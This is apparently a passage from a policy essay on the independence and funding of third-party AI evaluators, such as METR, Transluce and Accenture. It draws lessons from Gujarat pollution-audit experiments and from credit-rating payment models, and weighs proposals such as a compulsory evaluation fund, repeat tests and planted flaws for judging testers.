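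Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two blog posts about the Forum, thinks the standard is much too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) first objects that the employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

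Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own list of disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports his criticism of the standard, because a less candid evaluator could have omitted the job talks and still filled in the checklist correctly. He also names a METR researcher who contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company.

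The second gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which is now evaluating OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small stake may make no difference. But a rival's influence could make an evaluation unduly harsh, and readers might mistake that harshness for independence.

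He also argues that the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, doesn't address evaluators' hopes of being invited back, and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The hope of being invited back is the hardest of these to fix with a disclosure form, because every evaluator that wants more access has a reason to please the developer. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027. A longer contract that the developer couldn't end early would help more than another item on the checklist.

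The Forum could easily close the gap in the employment question by asking about the previous four years and any current talks about a job. It could also bar evaluators from joining the developer for a fixed period after an evaluation. OpenAI's terms for its four assessors already have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

### Who funds the nonprofits

A nonprofit that takes no fee from a developer still needs other funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces links between AI companies, the Forum's members and the charities that fund many of them. Much of the money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies.

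People move between these organisations too. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer and now sits on its board. He has also advised Transluce and co-founded AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum, previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity that makes grants in the field.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for environmental inspectors. He argues that the public won't trust evaluators funded this way, though he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He cites METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

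The criticism is persuasive, especially when readers can't see the evidence behind a conclusion. But it doesn't show that any finding was wrong, or in which direction donors would influence the findings. An investor in Anthropic may want a favourable report, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may want an alarming one, and sometimes one person is both. Shared views about which risks matter, the problem that Kalkar and colleagues raised, could do more harm than the donors' money.

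Evaluators with no such ties would also be hard to find. Few people know how to assess the training of an advanced model, and many of them learned by working for a company that trains one. A government could pay for the work, but it would still have to hire some of the same people.

Disclosure at least lets readers judge an evaluator's independence for themselves. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of the organization's 2025 income came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees. All of this was in unrestricted donations, and no money came from the companies themselves. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. It bars staff from evaluating a developer they work for, or one in which they or their spouse have a significant financial interest.

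These figures show that Transluce gets over five times as much money from employees of Anthropic as from employees of OpenAI, the company it is now evaluating. Any bias from this funding could therefore make Transluce too hard on OpenAI as well as too soft. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose money from employees of immediate competitors when it publishes its results.

Even so, 38% may understate Transluce's ties to the industry. The policy counts donors only if they worked for an AI developer when they gave, so it leaves out former employees who still own shares and investors who never worked for one. Transluce could also ask its largest donors whether they hold significant stakes in AI companies, and publish that total.

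METR also discloses some of its ties, saying on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens.

### What METR can do if Anthropic ignores it

Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this two days before the Accenture announcement and a month before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, but most of the criticism still applies.

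On independence, Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside rather than audit people they had lived with or dated. METR could apply the same rule to individual evaluators, though in such a small field it might lose some of its best people.

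Staffing is also a fair concern, because six people can examine a few important questions well but can't follow every training run and safeguard decision at a company of Anthropic's size. Work at OpenAI also adds to the demands on METR's staff. METR's recent fundraising should allow it to hire, and Anthropic has other evaluators. But if Accenture provides most of the extra staff, the least independent evaluator will do most of the work.

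The most serious criticism is Gyges's point that embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared them. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law and can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR can't delay a release or make Anthropic fix a problem.

Anthropic doesn't claim that METR has such powers. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and let them publish their conclusions and some of the evidence. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In the Accenture announcement, it says it remains responsible for the safety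 of its models.

METR's work is useful by this more modest standard. Before November, outsiders had little basis for estimating how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and now they have a figure from people who saw internal data. They also know that Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence, a fact it might not have volunteered. But this kind of accountability works only if outsiders act on what METR publishes. For example, a customer could switch to a competitor, or a regulator could open an investigation.

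A law could give evaluators some of the authority they lack. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028, so Anthropic won't be able to cancel the audit if it dislikes the result, though it will still choose and pay the auditor. METR, by contrast, doesn't need Anthropic's money but does need its permission to stay.

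## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat and evidence from credit ratings

Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly, and most buyers of red teaming also choose and pay their own vendors. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how this affects AI tests. Economists have run one on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories also chose and paid their auditors.

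### How the experiment worked

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

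Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were skipping the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

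| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, testing for the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings came to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

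### What changed in Gujarat

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

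Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% drop in emissions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that, and the estimate shrinks by a third or more when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% when a plant was slightly over.

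Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began for every plant in the new system at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

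Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, but another clause lets project owners assign audits themselves. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by payment and leave fees to later guidelines.

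### When credit-rating agencies began charging borrowers

Investors used to pay the agencies that rate bonds on how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

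S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. They rose only where S&P could expect a large fee or the issuer had a strong incentive to get a better rating, so a general loosening of S&P's standards is unlikely to explain the increase. The effect is much milder than the false reporting in Gujarat, perhaps because ratings are public and a default can embarrass the agency.

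Higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. The same may be true of AI testing, where contractors often see unreleased models that outsiders can't. A reform that stops developers from hiring their own testers would have to secure this access another way.

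### What carries over to AI testing

An AI developer can reward a lenient tester with more work, just as a factory in Gujarat could reward a lenient auditor. The auditor had to make up a pollution reading to please the factory, but a red team can please a developer without lying, by trying fewer attacks and reporting that it found nothing.

Cheating is much harder to detect in AI red-teaming than in pollution audits. The amount of soot in a chimney has a true value, which a second team can measure and compare with a known limit. A second team can check some AI tests almost as well. OpenAI and SecureBio, for example, got similar scores when they gave GPT-6 Astra the same virology questions. Jailbreak rates are harder to reproduce because they depend heavily on the number of attempts and the judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues have shown. An open-ended search for new flaws has no correct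 result to check against.

Replaying the attacks in a report confirms that the reported flaws are real, but a tester who wants to please the client will leave others out. Finding those omissions requires a second search, which will often find flaws that even an honest tester missed.

Planted flaws can help in judging a vendor, because whoever planted them knows what the vendor should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Suppose a careful vendor finds 60% of planted flaws and a careless one finds 40%, and that finding one flaw doesn't make finding another more likely. On one job with ten planted flaws, the careful vendor will find four or fewer about 17% of the time, so a low score is weak evidence of carelessness. Over ten such jobs, the careful vendor will find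 50 or fewer of the 100 flaws only about 3% of the time, while the careless one will do so about 98% of the time. A body that follows vendors across many clients can therefore judge them much better than any one client can.

Much of AI testing also lacks two other conditions that held in Gujarat. The experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, and more of them volunteered than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. If only two firms in the world can run a certain biological test, random assignment can only choose between those two, and the firm not chosen is the only one left to do the repeat test.

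Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off, and better audit reports may change little where nobody has the power to act on them. The European Commission has comparable power over AI models, but Illinois can only seek fines that are small for a large developer.

### A compulsory fund for AI evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for having AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A law would require companies to pay in advance into a common fund, with fees based on how much evaluation their products are likely to need. One body would license evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Companies could challenge an assignment if the evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but they couldn't pick a replacement.

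The developers' combined bill might be modest. If the fund bought 20 evaluations a year at $2 million each and fully repeated one in five of them, it would spend $48 million. A developer that owed a quarter of the total would pay $12 million, no matter which evaluators the administrator chose.

Most of the existing institutions that Kalkar and colleagues draw on are precedents for only half of the plan. American listed companies, for example, must pay a fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund the US government's reviews of new medicines, but government staff do the reviews. Meta put $130 million in a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, and the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Gujarat's current scheme matches the plan more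 closely than any of these.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a third body would assign agencies to rate complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC had to adopt the system unless it found a better one. The law firm Orrick reports that the SEC's study, published in December 2012, weighed three options and recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step. AI companies would probably resist assignment at least as hard as the financial industry, and most of the bodies in the plan by Kalkar and colleagues don't exist yet.

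The plan also chooses evaluators differently from the experiment. A committee would select them by rotation or from competing bids, judged first on quality and then on cost. This makes sense when a test requires rare skills, but it would give evaluators a reason to please the committee, whose members may come from the same small field. As a compromise, the committee could decide who is qualified for each kind of test, and a lottery could choose among them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators would with AI developers.

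Bidding could also bring back audits priced below the cost of doing them. The Gujarat researchers avoided this by setting a single fee that covered the estimated cost plus a small margin. Testing a support chatbot costs far less than testing a new flagship model, so a single fee wouldn't work for AI, but the administrator could publish a fixed fee for each type of test.

### Making repeat tests count

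Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Without such a reserve, a company would have to pay for a repeat test that could only make its product look worse.

Repeat tests deter careless work only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an evaluator with a $2 million contract can save $500,000 by cutting corners. If the administrator repeats one test in five, and a repeat exposes bad work half the time, the evaluator has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million, two and a half times the fee, to make honest work more profitable. Withholding the fee wouldn't be enough, but revoking the evaluator's licence, which would cost it several years of contracts, could be.

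The second team needs the same version of the model, the same access and the same amount of time. A developer may have changed the model by then, so it would have to keep the tested version available.

Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This removes the temptation to exaggerate, but it also leaves out the accuracy bonus, which may have mattered in Gujarat. The administrator could instead pay a small bonus based on the share of planted flaws that testers find over a year. Testers might then learn to look for the kinds of flaw that administrators plant and neglect stranger ones, so most of the fee should stay fixed.

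### Independence rules while developers still pay

Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter independence rules, but they think the evidence is too thin to recommend a particular payment model. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, separate auditing from consulting, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and developers. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, already includes some of these rules.

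Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors shouldn't depend on one client for much of their income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to meet the 15% limit and at least ten to meet the 10% limit, and there may not be that many developers of frontier models willing to hire it. They accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI. An auditor could also take on ordinary businesses as clients, which would reduce its dependence on developers as long as it didn't sell them fixes for the flaws it found.

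The ban on owning shares has a similar problem, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI companies and still hold stock. Brundage and colleagues would let these people help with an audit if they disclosed their holdings, but not lead it. They recognise that someone could then lead an audit in name only while a subcontractor did the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

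They wanted to see progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. More detailed proposals now exist, but in the largest new arrangement, between Anthropic and Accenture, the developer still pays directly.

Brundage and colleagues think it is promising to have insurers pay for audits, because an insurer loses money if an audit misses a serious risk. But an insurer, like the travel company, has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the most it can be made to pay, so it would still spend too little on tests for catastrophic risk.

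Smaller businesses could try some of this without a new law. The International Accord, under which clothing brands jointly pay for safety work in garment factories, shows that companies can set up a shared fund voluntarily. A travel industry association could collect a fee from its members, assign each one a vendor drawn from an approved list, and have a second vendor repeat one test in five. Members with the most to hide might not join the scheme, but customers and insurers could ask them why.
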